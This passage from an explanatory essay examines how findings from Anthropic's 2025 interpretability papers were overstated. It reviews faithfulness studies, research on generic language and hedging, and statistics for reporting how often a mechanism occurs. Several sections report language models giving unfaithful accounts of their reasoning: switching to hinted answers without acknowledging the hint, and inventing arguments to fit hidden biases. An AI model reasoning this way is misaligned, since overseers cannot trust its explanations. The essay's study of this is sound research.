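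VentureBeat put "sometimes lies" in its headline, but the article doesn't use the word "lies". It reports "instances" in which Claude's reasoning doesn't match what it claims. It also quotes the paper's sentence about one faithful example and two unfaithful ones, so a reader could work out that "sometimes" referred to two examples.

The example of the sum changed most in press coverage. PC Gamer used it to explain why chatbots are bad at maths, although Haiku had answered correctly. To explain wrong answers, researchers would have to trace sums that Haiku got wrong and find where the paths failed. PC Gamer also concluded that "you can't trust its explanations". This is sensible advice that other research supports, but the article bases it on one explanation of one sum.

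### Rates with planted hints

Lindsey and colleagues give no rate for any of the three behaviours. Researchers who measure unfaithful reasoning often plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues did this for Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main result, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

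Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to unauthorized access to the answer key. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer.

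Five of the six types of hint added text to the question, which makes 498 × 5 × 12 = 29,880 runs. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of them, and in 7,161 of those (69.7%) it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. The other 3,115, where the model switched without acknowledging the hint, are 30.3% of the switches but only about 10% of all the runs. A headline could quote either percentage as the rate at which models "hide their reasoning".

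Acknowledgement varied widely between models, from 39.7% in ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% in DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A few of the switches may also have been coincidences, where a model unsure of its answer happened to choose the suggested one and had no influence to report.

The result also depends on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%, the search followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the 69.7% above. For the professor's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Most of the models mentioned the professor, but Claude often classified the reasoning as not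 presenting the professor's view as a reason for the answer. The choice of method also moved Qwen3.5-27B from first place to seventh in the ranking.

Many reasoning models write a long section of thinking before a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 open models in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them the thinking acknowledged the hint but the answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. A user who sees only the answer will therefore usually not learn about the hint. But an omission is not in itself a false statement, so the gap supports the word "lie" less than it seems to. A short answer also leaves out most of what is in the thinking, so Young, who found a similar gap, goes too far in suggesting that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement.

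### Rates on ordinary questions

People rarely include a false answer key in their questions, so Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions without one. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, in which the right answer to one is yes and to the other is no. One pair, for example, might ask whether a river is south of a certain place and whether that place is south of the river. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times and wrote out its reasoning.

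A pair of questions counted as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model had to be at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other. Its answers to that whole group of questions had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5%. This leaning had to favour the wrong answer on the question with the lower accuracy. The proposed explanation is that the model has an unstated leaning and produces arguments to fit it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, compared hemispheres to answer one question about a river and a salt flat, but dismissed the same kind of comparison as meaningless when the question was reversed.

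Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the March 2025 paper, was unfaithful on 7.42% of the pairs, or about 359 of them. The highest rate was 13.49%, for GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only two unfaithful pairs, or 0.04%, when it was allowed to think briefly. Some of the unfaithful pairs may reflect faulty recall, since a change of wording can lead a model to recall different facts. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the models changed their arguments without changing the facts, which faulty recall cannot explain.

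These figures come from the version published in 2026, and earlier ones were much higher. Two earlier abstracts of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gave DeepSeek-R1's rate as 5.3% and 15.8%, compared with 0.37% in the 2026 version. Arcuschin and colleagues explain that they had repeatedly removed ambiguous questions, for which two apparently contradictory answers might both be right. Anyone quoting either earlier figure would now overstate the rate for that model at least fourteenfold.

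### Three rates for one model

The two kinds of test give such different results that it's easy to mistake them for a disagreement.

| Study | What counts as unfaithful | Out of | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Not acknowledging a hint | Answers influenced by a hint | 75% | 61% |
| Young | Not acknowledging a more explicit hint | Answers influenced by a hint (1,193 for R1) | – | 25% |
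| Arcuschin and colleagues | Inconsistent answers that fit an unstated leaning | 4,834 pairs of ordinary questions | 0.04% with thinking | 0.37% |

The planted-hint studies count only answers that a hint has already changed, and check whether the model's output acknowledges the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, including the great majority in which no hidden bias affected the result. Dividing 61% by 0.37% therefore would not show how much more honest DeepSeek-R1 is on ordinary questions. Even the two hint studies report different results for this model, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

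Any rate of unfaithfulness also depends on how hard the questions are, so the same model will have a higher rate on a hard test than on an easy one. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithfulness is more likely when a model has only a weak belief about the answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that unfaithfulness about the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty on every dataset and model tested, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The contrast between Haiku's square root and cosine examples fits this pattern.

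The low rates on ordinary questions don't show that the rest of the reasoning was faithful, because the test detects only inconsistent answers. A model that always answered 95 and always described carrying the 1 would pass it. It would also pass a planted-hint test, because nothing outside the model had influenced its answer. The studies with the largest samples therefore don't measure how often a model misdescribes its own arithmetic, the behaviour that PC Gamer called "the really funky bit".

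## What readers take from a sentence without "sometimes"

VentureBeat's headline on the March 2025 papers used "sometimes" for the claim that AI lies but didn't qualify the claim that it plans ahead. Whether that difference matters depends on what people infer from a generic sentence. Psychologists have tested this with invented animals, research findings and real headlines. Nearly all the evidence concerns health and psychology, so applying it to news about AI is an extrapolation.

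No fixed percentage makes a generic sentence true. As Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, people accept "ducks lay eggs" but not "ducks are female", although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. People also accept "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. A generic sentence can therefore be true of almost any share of cases, and the reader has to guess how large that share is.

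### Lorches with purple feathers

In *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (2010), Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman compared what people infer from a generic sentence with the evidence they need to accept it. They invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and randomly assigned each to one of two tasks. Some participants read sentences such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches have purple feathers, and judged whether the generic sentence was true.

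The estimates averaged about 95%. For the true-or-false task, the researchers averaged the percentages at which each person had answered "true". Cella and colleagues report this average as about 70%. *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics* (Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen, 2015) reports it as roughly 65% and adds that adults accepted generics even at 10%. When "most lorches" replaced "lorches", the gap disappeared, and both averages were a little under 80%.

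This way of scoring makes people look stricter than they are. Someone who accepts the sentence at 50%, 70% and 90% gets a score of (50 + 70 + 90) ÷ 3 = 70%, although 50% was enough.

Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 112 American adults and found a gap at least as large. In a further study with 213 adults, they described either animals or groups of people on a remote island and found about the same gap for both. That is surprising, because people expect human groups to vary more. When the researchers told other participants only that three members of a group had some property, those participants assumed the animals were more alike than the people. Reading a generic sentence seems to have made participants less cautious about generalizing across people.

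Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, doubt that generics are special. They argue that the scoring hid a similar gap for "most", because someone who accepts "most" for anything above half would say "true" at 70% and 90% and score 80%. They instead asked participants for the lowest percentage that would make a sentence true. Among 114 people, the gap was about ten points for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically", but was not statistically significant for plain generics. In a second experiment, with properties like "deadly red feathers", they found a gap for every kind of sentence except those with "all", which were included only as a check.

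The amount of evidence people need before they accept a generic therefore depends on how researchers ask. The other half of the original finding is more secure, because both groups of researchers found that people take a plain generic to cover more of a category than a sentence with "most". Reuter and colleagues found the same for "usually". A frequency word lowers readers' estimates, but they can still be too high.

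### From lorches to Claude

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Judging by the scores for lorches, many people would accept "Claude plans ahead when it writes poetry" on that evidence. A reader who sees only that sentence, and treats it like the one about feathers, will assume Claude plans ahead in about 95% of poems. That is about 45 percentage points above the finding, even though the writer could defend the sentence and the reader understood it in the normal way. If the writer also drops "when it writes poetry", the reader may apply the 95% to everything Claude writes.

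This calculation assumes that people interpret the two sentences the same way, and they may not. The sentence about lorches generalizes over many animals, while the one about Claude generalizes over occasions when a single model does something. Readers also know nothing about lorches, but most have some opinion of AI.

Readers might also take the sentence to describe an ability. Cella and colleagues describe earlier work in which people took sentences like "ticks carry Lyme disease" to be about what ticks are disposed to do, and gave lower estimates than for other generics. "Claude plans ahead" could similarly mean that Claude is able to plan, which the rabbit experiment supports for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Readers can't tell from a headline which meaning the writer intended.

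### Real headlines and expert readers

The effect is much smaller in real headlines. Clelland and Haigh, in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, took 18 headlines from Google News, such as one reporting that stroke patients recover arm use with virtual reality. They wrote a second version of each with "some" ("some stroke patients") and a third in the past tense ("recovered"). Each of 101 readers saw one version of every headline and estimated what percentage of the group would benefit.

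The average was 54.2% for the generic headlines and 50.0% for those with "some". Readers also rated the findings with "some" as slightly less important (5.27 against 5.43 on a scale from 0 to 7) and guessed that the studies were smaller. The past tense did not significantly change any of the ratings.

One word changed the estimate by about four points, and even the generic headlines led to estimates far below 95%, probably because people know treatments don't work for everyone. Cella and colleagues discuss a similar theory, in which listeners assume that a generic describes something very common unless their background knowledge suggests otherwise. Few readers know how often a language model plans a rhyme, so their guesses about Claude may be closer to those about lorches than to those about stroke patients.

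Experiments with experts also suggest that background knowledge affects how broadly readers interpret a conclusion. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (*Generics in science communication*, 2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge, and participants rated how widely it applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Scientists from other fields and experts in the humanities did not differ significantly from laypeople, although both groups were small. Advanced education alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the more cautious reading.

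If this also holds for AI, an interpretability researcher who writes that models "think ahead" will probably understand the sentence more narrowly than most of its readers. Colleagues who check the draft are unlikely to notice the problem, because they share the researcher's background.

Unlike Clelland and Haigh, Peters and colleagues found that readers took a claim more narrowly when it was in the past tense, by 0.36 points on average across all the groups they tested. They suggest that their result differed because they included experts, and psychologists did respond to the past tense much more strongly than laypeople. For the general public, "Claude planned ahead" may limit the claim little more than "Claude plans ahead", so "sometimes" is the safer choice.

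### Papers, press releases and news

Generic sentences are already common in research papers before a finding reaches the press. DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019), in *Generic language in scientific communication*, analysed 1,149 psychology articles. According to UC Santa Cruz (2019), where Callanan works, 89% of the research summaries contained generic language. Callanan contrasts saying what the five-year-olds in a study did with saying what five-year-olds do. Some of those generalizations may have been well supported, so the 89% is not an error rate.

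*Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986), the best-known early account of how popular coverage drops a paper's qualifications, compares research papers with popular articles about them. One paper, on a tropical bee that eats carrion, said that the bees "appear to" break down flesh with a secretion and described their comings and goings as "suggesting" that they pass the food on to other workers. The popular version stated both as fact.

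Fahnestock attributes such changes to the different purposes of papers and popular articles. Scientists writing a paper have to convince other experts that a finding is real, which is easier if the finding isn't too strange. A paper on the unusually uniform genes of cheetahs therefore mentioned elephant seals, moose and other animals with little genetic variation. Popular writers have to show that a finding is worth reading about, and the popular account of the cheetah research left those animals out. Scientists also make claims in interviews that are not in their papers, as Batson did in 2025.

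Another of Fahnestock's examples is a disputed 1980 paper on boys' and girls' scores in a mathematics test. The paper reads, "We favor the hypothesis that" the differences result from superior male ability, and it acknowledges that many other explanations fit the data. *Newsweek* quoted the sentence accurately but left out those first five words, which turned a preferred hypothesis into a conclusion. Even a hedge in the same sentence as the claim is easy to cut off if it comes at the beginning, as "in this example" does in the Dallas case.

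Fahnestock chose pairs of articles that illustrate the point, so they cannot show how common the pattern is. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) counted cases of exaggeration in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*. They collected 462 health-related press releases that 20 British universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper by giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or applying a result from animals or cells to people. Changing "can increase cancer risk" to "increases cancer risk" counted as making a stronger causal claim.

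| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release did | News stories, if it did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| From animals or cells to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 86% corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 and 10% to odds of about 1 to 9. The ratio between those odds is about 56, but stories that followed an exaggerated release were only about nine times as likely to be exaggerated.

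Most stories that followed an accurate release were accurate too. Similarly, ZME Science (2022) reports on a computer analysis of science news which found that journalists generally kept to the level of certainty in the research. Neither result supports the popular view that reporters are the main source of hype. But a story can keep the certainty of a finding and still widen its scope, for example by keeping "suggests" and dropping the name of the model.

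Sumner and colleagues only observed what universities and newspapers had done, so they cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist may have told the press office and the reporter the same thing, or everyone may tend to overstate some findings. To separate these explanations, researchers have to alter the releases. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment on 312 releases from nine press offices. Of these, 89 served as controls, 64 had to match their headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, 79 had to include an explicit statement about cause and effect, and 80 had to do both. An AI laboratory could run a similar test on its company posts by adding a success rate to only some of them.

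The parallel with AI is closest for two kinds of exaggeration. Applying a result from mice to people resembles applying one from Haiku to "AI", and strengthening a causal claim resembles changing "find some evidence" to "explains". Sumner and colleagues did not count missing frequency words separately. The releases they studied also came from universities, whereas Anthropic sells the model that its post describes and so has more to gain from an impressive result.

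### Summaries by language models

Many people now learn about research from chatbot summaries, which can also drop hedges. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader generalizations than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

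Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but developers have since replaced most of the tested models, so these percentages may not apply to current chatbots. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. They also propose testing models for this kind of error before people rely on them.

The 2026 experiment by Peters and colleagues may help explain why hedges disappear. They asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the same questions 50 times each. Both models rated the conclusions as more widely applicable than laypeople did. The models also rated the conclusions as much more credible, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. When asked for the best way to report a typical finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic in 52% of its answers, while 6% of the human participants chose it. One of its explanations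 was that hedging "can dilute the message". DeepSeek, like most people, usually preferred "this study suggests", so not all models prefer generics.

Some of the short summaries in the paper by Lindsey and colleagues have no hedges, so a chatbot could produce an unhedged summary by repeating the paper's wording.

### What a hedge costs

Authors and press officers may leave out limits because they expect readers to trust them less or reporters to lose interest. Experiments on trust give mixed results. Jensen found in 2008 that disclosing uncertainty in news about cancer research increased trust, and in 2016 Retzbach and colleagues found a marginal gain in trust in scientists generally. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, a larger experiment by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues with four news stories and 1,082 readers, found that hedged stories left people less fatalistic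 about cancer. But when Corbett and Durfee added an outside expert who pointed out the research's limitations to a story on global warming, readers were less certain that the warming was real. Adding a paragraph on the wider research made readers more certain.

These experiments measure different things, and a reader can trust a scientist more while believing a particular claim less. Peters and colleagues asked about the claims themselves, and conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored 0.14 points lower on credibility than plain generics on a five-point scale. The difference is small and not obviously bad, since readers ought to be less confident in a claim when its authors are. Conclusions in the past tense scored 0.05 points higher than generics, although participants also took them to apply less widely.

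The type of hedge therefore seems to matter. Participants complained that conclusions with "might" were almost uninformative, and one remarked that nobody needs a study to write them. The past tense limits a claim to what happened without expressing any doubt that it happened. "In this example" works similarly, so it may take less information out of a claim than "might" does, but Peters and colleagues did not test that phrase. When asked which wording would best report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and 16% chose the past tense.

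The evidence on coverage is fairly reassuring for careful authors. Sumner and colleagues found that exaggerated press releases led to at least one news story slightly more often than accurate ones (59% against 52% for advice, 57% against 50% for causal claims, and 50% against 43% for claims about people). None of these differences was statistically significant. But all three favor exaggeration, and the confidence intervals include advantages of more than 20 percentage points, so the data don't rule out a real benefit.

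Explicit caveats did not appear to put reporters off. Among releases about correlations, 69% of those with a caveat about cause and effect led to news, compared with 51% of those without one. Few releases had such a caveat, and the interval for the difference runs from about zero to 35 points, so this is weak evidence that caveats attract reporters. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) turned to releases from scientific journals and found that caveats in a release tend to lead to more caveats in the news. A company as prominent as Anthropic is probably even less likely to lose coverage by adding a caveat, because reporters would hardly have ignored its March 2025 papers over one more sentence about how often the method worked.

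## How to calculate and state how often a mechanism occurs

The word "sometimes" keeps readers from assuming that a model always does something, but it can describe a mechanism that operates on 2% of prompts or one that operates on 90%. A percentage distinguishes these cases only if readers also know what the researchers counted and how they chose it.

### What a prevalence claim needs

To estimate how often a mechanism occurs, researchers need a defined population of prompts, a rule for sampling from it, and a criterion for deciding whether the mechanism is present in each case. They can then report a count, such as 35 out of 50, with an interval that accounts for random variation between samples. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true share in about 95% of repeated samples.

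Few published figures include all of this. Even for ordinary tests of what models can do, most researchers report a score without an error bar, as if it were exact, according to *evalci* (2026). The table compares three figures on mechanisms, two from Lindsey and colleagues and one from Patel and colleagues.

| | Planned words in Haiku's poems | Injected words in Haiku's poems | Middle steps in Gemma-2-2B |
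|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Poems, not described | Poems, not described | Simple questions about capitals |
| Sampling | Not stated | Random | Researchers wrote all the questions |
| Criterion | Features for a planned word | Line ends with the injected word | Features for the state or country |
| Count | "About half" | 70%, from 25 poems | 99 of 100 |

The criterion for the injected words is unclear, because the eight lines that Lindsey and colleagues print as successes include the one ending in "hare". Either they counted more generously than they describe, or that line should not be on the list. The population that the 25 poems came from is also unclear. One begins "There once was a bot named Claude", so they probably didn't all come from an ordinary anthology.

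If the population is just the 100 questions that Patel and colleagues wrote, then 99% is the exact share and needs no interval. An interval becomes necessary when someone treats those questions as a sample of all similar ones, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for tests of language models. The interval for 99 out of 100 then runs from about 95% to nearly 100%. But the calculation assumes that the questions were drawn at random, which is not true of questions that researchers write to a single pattern.

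### A percentage of which prompts?

In the earlier hypothetical case of 100 questions about capitals, 25 graphs are readable and 20 of those show the two-step route. Researchers could correctly report that the mechanism occurs in 80% of the prompts with readable graphs or in 20% of all the prompts they tried. The first figure leaves out three quarters of the attempts. The second is a minimum, because it counts the mechanism as absent from every prompt with an unreadable graph.

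Neither figure answers the question that most readers have, which is how often the mechanism operates on the prompts that users send. That depends on what users ask for:

share of users' prompts = sum over all kinds of prompt of (how common that kind is × how often the mechanism occurs in it)

If 1% of requests were for rhyming poems and the model planned rhymes in half of those poems, it would plan rhymes in 0.5% of all requests. An article could then report the same finding as "half the time" or as "one request in 200". The 1% is invented. A developer could replace it with a real figure from its own records, which outside researchers usually don't have.

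### When every case succeeds, or none does

Interpretability papers often report that an experiment worked on every prompt in a small set. If the mechanism's true share of the population is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn prompts will all show it is *pⁿ*. The lower end of a 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 2.5%, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end:

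lower bound = 0.025^(1/*n*)

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives this formula and the corresponding upper bound when no prompt shows the mechanism, 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*).

| Randomly drawn prompts | Lowest plausible share if all show the mechanism | Highest plausible share if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 69% | 31% |
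| 25 | 86% | 14% |
| 100 | 96% | 3.6% |

Jacopin reports one result in this form. In each of two models, an intervention had its greatest effect at the last position of the prompt on four out of four prompts, and the paper gives the interval as 40% to 100%. The phrase "on every prompt tested" would also have been true, but it would have made the result sound much stronger.

These bounds come from the exact method, which guarantees at least the stated level of confidence but tends to give wide intervals. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) prefer the Wilson interval, which is usually narrower, or a Bayesian one. They compared methods on 80,000 simulated tests with known true rates. The textbook formula, an average plus or minus about two standard errors, did badly on small samples. When every case succeeds, it gives 100% with no margin of error, even for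 a sample of one. The better methods also differ on tiny samples. For one success in one attempt, the lower bound is 21% with the Wilson method and 2.5% with the exact method, so authors should name the method they used.

None of these bounds applies to an example that researchers chose because it worked, such as the Dallas prompt. If a mechanism occurs on 1% of prompts, someone who tries 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding it at least once. If they published only that case, the record would be one success in one attempt, and even the lower bound of 2.5% would be above the true rate of 1%.

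If none of *n* random cases shows the mechanism and *n* is above about 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* for the mechanism's rate, *p*. The rule is derived by setting (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* equal to 5%. It puts the whole 5% on one side, so it gives 3% for 100 cases where the table has 3.6%. Jacopin made 60 changes to models using random features or directions instead of the chosen one. None raised the probability of the target word above 0.007%, whereas the chosen features raised it to 48% in one model and 85% in another. If we treat the 60 changes as a single random sample, the upper limit is about 5% for the share of such random changes that would raise the probability above 0.007%.

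A count of zero is only as reliable as the search that produced it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from their absence. The same check applies to the poem in which Nainani and colleagues found no plan. Even if the test were perfect and the poem were chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of poems with a plan would run from 0% to 97.5%.

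### Prompts the method cannot read

The calculations so far assume that researchers get an answer for every prompt they draw. Suppose instead that the method works on a share *q* of the prompts and finds the mechanism in a share *r* of those. If all these detections and non-detections are correct, then

*qr* ≤ true share ≤ *qr* + (1 − *q*)

The two ends correspond to none and all of the unreadable prompts using the mechanism.

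Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of their prompts, so *q* is about 0.25. They don't give *r* for any mechanism. If, for example, every readable graph had shown the mechanism, *r* would be 1 and the true share would lie between about 25% and 100%. The width of the range is 1 − *q*, or about 75 percentage points, for any value of *r*. Testing more prompts would narrow the range only if the method also worked on a larger share of them.

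Epidemiologists had the same problem in spring 2020, when hardly anyone had been tested for COVID-19. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated that about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test by 6 April. With nothing known about the rest, the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range of more than 99 percentage points. They narrowed the range by assuming that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested ones, which was reasonable because people generally needed symptoms, or contact with an infected person, to get a test. This lowered the upper limit for Illinois to 51.7%, even after allowing for tests that missed infections.

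The equivalent assumption in interpretability is that the mechanism is at least as common in readable graphs as in unreadable ones. The upper limit then falls from *qr* + (1 − *q*) to *r*. In the capitals example, where *q* = 0.25 and *r* = 0.8, the range shrinks from 20–95% to 20–80%. The assumption is plausible for a simple mechanism like the two-step route, since a short chain of clear features makes a graph easier to read. It would be risky for planning, because a model that compares several possible endings at once might produce a graph too tangled for researchers to read. When *r* = 1, the upper limit is 100% with or without the assumption.

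### Mechanisms the method misses

A method can also work well enough to produce a readable graph and still miss the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues raise this possibility for the half of the poems in which they found no planned words. If their tool detects a share *s* of the real cases and never reports a plan where there is none, then

true share = 0.5 ÷ *s*

If *s* = 1, Haiku planned in 50% of the poems. If *s* = 0.8, it planned in 62.5%, and if *s* = 0.5, it planned in all of them. Here *s* can't be below 0.5, because the true share would then exceed 100%.

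The assumption about false detections is doubtful. A "rabbit" feature might be active at the line break without any influence on the line, and a count of active features would include it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction for both kinds of error, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (*m* + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

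Here *m* is the measured share and *t* is the share of cases without the mechanism that the tool correctly reports as negative. If the tool detected every real plan but also reported a plan in 10% of the poems that had none, the true share would be (0.5 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.9 − 1), or 44%. So "at least half" is justified only if false detections are negligible.

False detections distort a measured rate most when the mechanism is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers of scientific papers had made similar criticisms. On a set of pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. Correcting for these errors barely changes a measured rate of 20% but lowers a measured rate of 6% to 3.3%. The paper reports corrected and uncorrected rates side by side, so readers can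 see how much the judge's errors affect them.

Nobody has a comparable set of poems for Haiku where it is already known whether a plan is present. In open models, researchers could roughly estimate *s* by checking the features against activation patching, which doesn't rely on features.

### An interval for the 70%

The injection experiment comes closest to a proper prevalence claim, although it measures how often an injected word steers Haiku, not how often Haiku plans. Lindsey and colleagues report 70% without a count. They injected two words, "rabbit" and "green", in 25 poems, which makes 50 lines if they tried each word in each poem, and 70% of 50 is 35. The result can't be exactly 70% of 25 lines, because that would be 17.5. For 35 out of 50, the Wilson interval is roughly 56% to 81%, and the exact interval is about a point wider at each end.

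That interval treats the 50 lines as independent, but each poem supplied two of them. Some first lines may be easy to steer towards any word and others hard, so the result for "rabbit" gives some information about the result for "green". Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such cases. With two results per poem, it simplifies to

clustered error = simple error × √(1 + *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two results from the same poem. If they were unrelated, *ρ* would be 0 and nothing would change. If they always succeeded or failed together, *ρ* would be 1, the 50 lines would be worth only 25, and the interval would widen to about 50% to 84%. The correlation could also be negative, for example if lines about animals suited "rabbit" and lines about landscapes suited "green", and then the interval would be too wide already. Lindsey and colleagues could settle this from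 their own data. The correction can be large when a cluster has many members, and on one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that it tripled the error.

Intervals of this kind don't account for the choice of words. Two words are a very small sample of the words one could inject, and Jacopin's experiments suggest that the choice of feature can matter enormously. If each of 100 randomly drawn poems were tested with a different word, a result of 70% would have an interval of about 60% to 78%, which would account for variation across words as well as poems.

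Jacopin's negative result has a similar weakness. Copying the state at the line break changed the rhyme in so few of 1,260 lines that Jacopin puts the smallest detectable rate at 1.4%. That figure is a good guide to how often a line changes within the pairings of poems tested, but there were only seven pairings, with 180 lines each. Even if none of the seven had shown any effect, up to 41% of all such pairings could still have one.

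### Prevalence inference in neuroscience

Neuroscientists already have a method for generalizing from single cases to a population. Most of their studies average a measurement over all participants and test whether the average differs from zero. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, instead test each participant separately, count those who show the effect, and use the count to estimate what share of the population would show it.

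They illustrate this with a change in brain waves that appears in 24 of 30 people. Each test has a 5% chance of reporting an effect where there is none, so the raw 80% is slightly too high. With *k* positive results among *n* people and a false positive rate of *α*, the estimate is

share = (*k*/*n* − *α*) ÷ (1 − *α*)

which comes to (0.80 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or 79%. The interval runs from 61% to 91%. It is a 96% interval, because Ince and colleagues want to remind readers that the customary 95% is arbitrary.

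They estimate only the share of people in whom this test would detect the effect, which is a lower bound on the share who have it. They don't correct for missed cases, because that would require knowing the test's sensitivity, which varies from person to person with the size of the effect. Interpretability researchers could do the same, and "features that our method can detect" would accurately describe what they counted in the poems.

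To apply the method to a language model, researchers would replace participants with prompts. They would draw the prompts at random, run the same intervention on each, and use random features to measure how often the test gives a false positive.

A mechanism is rarely just present or absent. In the Dallas case, the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut, and on another question the shortcut might contribute most to the answer. Ince and colleagues account for such differences by calculating the share of participants whose effect exceeds each of a series of thresholds. Researchers could likewise report the share of questions about capitals on which suppressing the middle step lowers the probability of the right answer by at least 10, 50 or 90 percentage points.

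Even small samples can be informative. In a later article, *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022) calculate that positive results in 4 of 5 participants, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50 would each put the population share at 25% or more. They add that the method cannot work with a single participant. They developed it partly because other scientists tend to dismiss careful studies of a few people as case studies. Interpretability has nearly the opposite problem, since its case studies often reach the public as general facts.

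The same article lists deep neural networks among the things one could count, so the unit can also be a whole model. A claim about "AI" needs a count of models. Ma and Rui found that the rhyme depended on the line break in one model out of 14, which is a start, but 14 models from three families are not a random sample of AI systems. Similarly, a hundred questions that differ only in the name of a city are not independent, and an interval calculated as if they were will be too narrow.

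### One finding as three claims

A paper can state the finding about rhymes as an existence claim, a bounded claim or a prevalence claim. The prevalence claim here uses invented numbers because nobody has published real ones.

| Kind of claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Existence | "In one couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku had represented the word 'rabbit' before it began the line, and suppressing that representation changed the ending." |
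| Bounded | "Researchers found signs of a planned rhyme in about half of the poems they examined. If those signs were all genuine, Claude 3.5 Haiku planned in somewhere between half and all of those poems." |
| Prevalence | "In 200 couplets drawn at random from users' requests, suppressing the planned word changed the ending in 96 (48%, 95% Wilson interval 41% to 55%)." |

Anthropic could have published the bounded claim in March 2025 without a new experiment. The prevalence claim would require a new sample and a test of whether Haiku uses the planned word. A headline has no room for an interval, but "Claude model sometimes picks its rhyme before writing the line" is short enough, and the evidence supports it.

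## Proposed reporting rules and the objections to them

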